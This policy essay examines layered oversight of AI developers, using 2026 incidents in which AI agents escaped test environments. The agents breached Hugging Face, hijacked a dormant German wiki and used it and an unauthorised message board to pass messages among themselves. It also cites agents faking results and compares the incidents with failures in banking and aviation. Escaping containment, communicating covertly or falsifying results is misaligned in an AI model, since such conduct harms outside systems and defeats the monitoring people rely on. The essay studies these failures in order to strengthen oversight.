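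Pressure can also work in the other direction. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* notes that reports emerged within days of the signing that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. California and the EU answer to different voters from the White House, so one election can't stop all of them from acting. That is a good reason to involve several governments, even if their rules overlap.

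### Who noticed in 2026

The incidents in which AI models reached external systems from test environments are the best available evidence on whether the layers check one another. They took place before the accord, but the companies involved already had safety teams, outside evaluators and boards. The dates for the two largest cases come from the companies' own reports, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Nolan describes Meta's case. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* covers another OpenAI case, in which agents took over a dormant website for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another.

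| Case | Who noticed | Who learned of it, and when | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July; an OpenAI alert followed on 19 July | Hugging Face and the public learned of OpenAI's role on 21 July | A training pause, an outside investigation and California's lawsuit |
| Anthropic, three incidents from April onwards | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic contacted its contractor and the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July | Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and discussed an outside review with METR |
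| Meta | Unclear | The public, in early August | The contractor blamed a misconfigured test |
| OpenAI and the German wiki, spring | OpenAI's leaders knew weeks before the company disclosed it; outside researchers also found it | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September; the European Commission would not say when it received a report | OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such events |

No auditor, board committee or regulator appears in the second column. The layers above the company's own staff responded to these incidents only after others had discovered them.

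OpenAI had earlier chances to discover its problem. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. On 5 July security staff opened an incident after the agents' activity had caused an outage. They repaired the affected service, and testing resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The two groups each knew part of the problem, but nobody combined what they knew. An outside auditor would not have helped much without speaking to both groups.

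In both accounts of the attack, the victim noticed it before OpenAI did, but the accounts conflict on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that its own security team had discovered the activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A court may have to settle which account is correct.

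OpenAI's monitors did not cover these tests, and this gap affected several layers at once. There was no alert for a checker to follow up, no incident log entry for an auditor to sample and nothing to report to the directors. OpenAI now thinks its current system for reading the models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The whole field had the same gap. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran these tests without the safeguards that protect customers, and trusted the test environment to contain the model. The UK's AI Security Institute also switched off important safeguards in its July tests. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. People who all regard testing as the safe part of the process will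 leave it unmonitored. People throughout Japan's nuclear industry made a similar assumption about the safety of their plants.

Irregular, the testing firm in Meta's case, also worked for Anthropic. Nolan reports that Irregular described Meta's incident as the same type of misconfiguration as Anthropic's. Someone who saw the firm's work for every client would have had a better chance of recognising a pattern than an auditor who examined only Anthropic, who could have judged the error a one-off.

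Most encouragingly, Anthropic found its incidents quickly once it looked. It started two days after OpenAI's disclosure, went through 141,006 test runs and had identified all three incidents by the next day. For about three months beforehand, neither Anthropic, its contractor nor the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed them. Nobody ordered the review, and Anthropic learned what specifically to look for from a rival's public admission rather than from any of its formal layers of governance.

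If OpenAI had reported only to California, in confidence, Anthropic might still not know what its own models did in April. According to CalMatters (2025), incident reports sent to the state are exempt from public records requests. The state shares them with legislators and the governor, sometimes with trade secrets removed, and its first summary is not due until 2027.

The higher layers did better once they knew. OpenAI regularly briefed the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversaw the company's review, and three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Foo (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic informed the European Commission before their public disclosures. But *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that although the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the AI Act, future incidents may not be.

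The number of other incidents that went unnoticed depends partly on what counts as an incident. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites an account that puts the number of incidents at frontier developers in the tens of thousands. Most of those were presumably minor, but no layer outside the companies can verify that.

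### What happened to the three lines in banking

Banks used the Three Lines Model before the financial crisis of 2007–08, but it did not protect them. A British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded in 2013 that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". The commission found that responsibilities had become blurred and that staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. Many followed the procedures without exercising judgement.

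A trading loss at JPMorgan Chase shows how lines of defense can share a blind spot. In January 2012 the bank changed how it measured the risk of a large portfolio managed from London, and the reported risk fell by about half. Traders, risk managers, executives and the bank's federal supervisor all received the lower figure. The bank lost roughly $6 billion on the portfolio that year. Some alarms worked, and the bank recorded more than 300 breaches of the office's risk limits in four months. But managers tended to explain the breaches away or raise the limits, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

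In a 2015 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto proposed counting external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line of defence. They argued that the first line earned more by taking more risk, the second often lacked independence and skill, and internal auditors judged risks badly. They wanted internal auditors, external auditors and supervisors to exchange information regularly.

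The exchange of information is the valuable part of a four-line system for AI. Under the accord, an auditor who finds that the checker signed off on summaries tells only the company's directors. In a four-line system, the auditor would also tell a regulator, who could tell the auditor about incidents the company had not mentioned.

The label is less helpful. A bank that thinks of its supervisor as one of its own lines of defence may relax, and a supervisor in constant contact with the bank's auditors may come to share their view of the bank. The supervisor would then be a fourth layer in the column of the table where extra layers hardly matter. The exchange would be safer if each body wrote down its own view before reading the others'.

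### Boeing and the aviation regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing employees who represented the agency but remained on the company's payroll. The aircraft had a new flight-control system that could push its nose down on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged that the outcome would have been catastrophic. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that some of the employees representing the FAA knew about this test result, and found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who represented the FAA, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure.

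Several layers had formally approved the Boeing 737 MAX: Boeing's engineers, the FAA's representatives at Boeing, the FAA and then aviation authorities abroad. The representatives, who had the evidence, worked for Boeing. The FAA was independent but did not have that evidence, and the foreign authorities relied on the FAA. All of them accepted the same assumption about how fast pilots would react.

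There are reasonable arguments for delegation. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. American airlines had also had very few fatal accidents under the same system in the previous decade. AI regulators are much shorter of staff than the FAA, so they will have to rely on company employees or hired auditors for most of the detailed work.

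A law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA the power to approve the appointment of individual representatives and prohibited a manufacturer's managers from interfering with them. An AI regulator could delegate checks to a frontier developer's own team on similar terms, approving the team's head and giving its members a protected way to report to a named official. The regulator should itself check the assumptions on which everything else depends, such as whether a test environment really prevents a model from escaping.

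### Do extra layers do more harm than good?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that hiring more guards can make a nuclear plant less secure. The new guards may share a weakness with the old ones or leave the work to them, and managers who feel better protected may take more risks.

A psychology experiment gives an idea of how large the second effect could be. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané arranged for students to overhear what sounded like a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. If five people each had a 31% chance of acting, independently of one another, the chance that none would act is 0.69^5, or about 16%. Lone witnesses failed to act 15% of the time, so the four extra witnesses would not have made help more likely.

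Professional inspectors with written duties should do better than students caught by surprise. In the earlier example, where one layer misses 30% of faults, four independent layers would do worse than that single layer only if each missed more than about 74%. Sharing responsibility would therefore have to more than double each layer's miss rate. The more common harm is the kind seen at OpenAI, where people noticed something but it did not reach those who could have acted on it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

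False confidence is harder to detect. A board with four layers may believe that they miss 0.81% of faults when they really miss 10.2%. It might then approve experiments it would have refused with only one layer. In the same example, four layers with a shared weakness miss about a third as many faults as one layer does, so carelessness would cancel the benefit if the company produced about three times as many dangerous faults. That is possible, especially if, because of the accord, investors and politicians as well as directors believe that somebody has the problem under control.

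Delay is the easiest of these drawbacks to reduce. Four two-week reviews take eight weeks in sequence but two in parallel, and an audit of the company's general procedures doesn't have to delay any particular model. Reviewers who work in parallel also can't copy one another's conclusions. But outside layers are far too slow to deal with a model already acting on the internet. METR and its colleagues arrived at OpenAI more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

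*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) adds that more layers make the whole system harder to understand, which makes mistakes more likely. A capable attacker may also get through any number of weak defences with little extra effort. This objection is stronger for technical barriers than for oversight bodies, but it applies to both if models learn to mislead the people who examine them. OpenAI's agents got past several barriers in July. The company had moved training offline by November, which probably protects the public better than another committee would.

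The main reply, from the same essay, is that a layer can be useful even if it seldom stops an attack, because it may slow the attacker down or raise an alarm. The arithmetic supports this, since even with the shared cause, a second layer cuts the rate of missed faults from 30% to 14.4%, and a third cuts it to 11%. After that, a company's money is better spent on reducing the shared cause than on another layer. Halving the shared cause, from 10% of cases to 5%, would cut the four-layer rate to about 5.5%.

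### Making the layers more independent

The layers could check one another better if auditors and regulators had a separate source of evidence, and this change would help most. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI supplied the data, and METR told the company that the first set was too incomplete. OpenAI responded well and invited the researchers back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set. To avoid depending on such goodwill, computers could automatically copy the list of all test and training runs, along with the network records, to a store that the company can read but not alter. An auditor or regulator could then choose what to examine from the complete list. Sawaf makes a more ambitious proposal for a layer of judgement that connects to an AI system while it runs but sits outside it, with its decisions open to inspection. Either system would attract thieves, so inspectors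 might have to work on the company's premises.

At least one layer should rely on evidence that a model can't easily influence. The model produces its own test answers and written reasoning, so network traffic is a better source. The alert that finally exposed the agents' activity inside OpenAI came from ordinary cybersecurity monitoring. Outside testers should keep some of their tasks secret from the company and from one another, so that a flaw in one set of tasks doesn't affect every set.

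Companies should report incidents to one another as well as to their overseers. Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer that discovers an escape should tell the other developers within a day or two, with enough detail for them to search their own records. A contractor that finds an error in one client's test should have to warn every other client. Neither rule requires publishing details that would help an attacker, and sharing warnings is unlikely to raise serious antitrust problems.

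Someone other than the developer should investigate the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to lead or review such investigations, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR would probably do some of this work, so it has an interest in the proposal. The precedent of American aviation is a stronger argument. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, is separate from the regulator, the FAA, and can criticise it. Airlines can't set the dates that an investigation covers. An AI investigator would need a law to give it the same independence and authority.

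Reducing the influence of money and careers is harder when there are so few experts. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient reviewer. They also want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", much like the standards board Manheim and colleagues proposed. They recommend a waiting period when people move between companies and auditors, but a long one would remove many of the best-qualified people from the market. Six months might be a reasonable compromise at first, combined with public funding to train investigators from cybersecurity, banking and aviation, who would bring different assumptions.

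Every open fault also needs one named owner, who should have to explain each week why it remains unfixed, though the checking team and the board committee can both follow its progress.

Companies could measure how independent their layers are by planting harmless faults and recording who finds them. A regulator might secretly arrange for 100 such faults over a year, such as a switched-off monitor, a test result missing from a file or a summary that leaves out a failure. If each of four layers misses about 30, and their misses are independent, about one fault should get past all four. If ten get past, the layers share a weakness, and the regulator can look for what those ten have in common.
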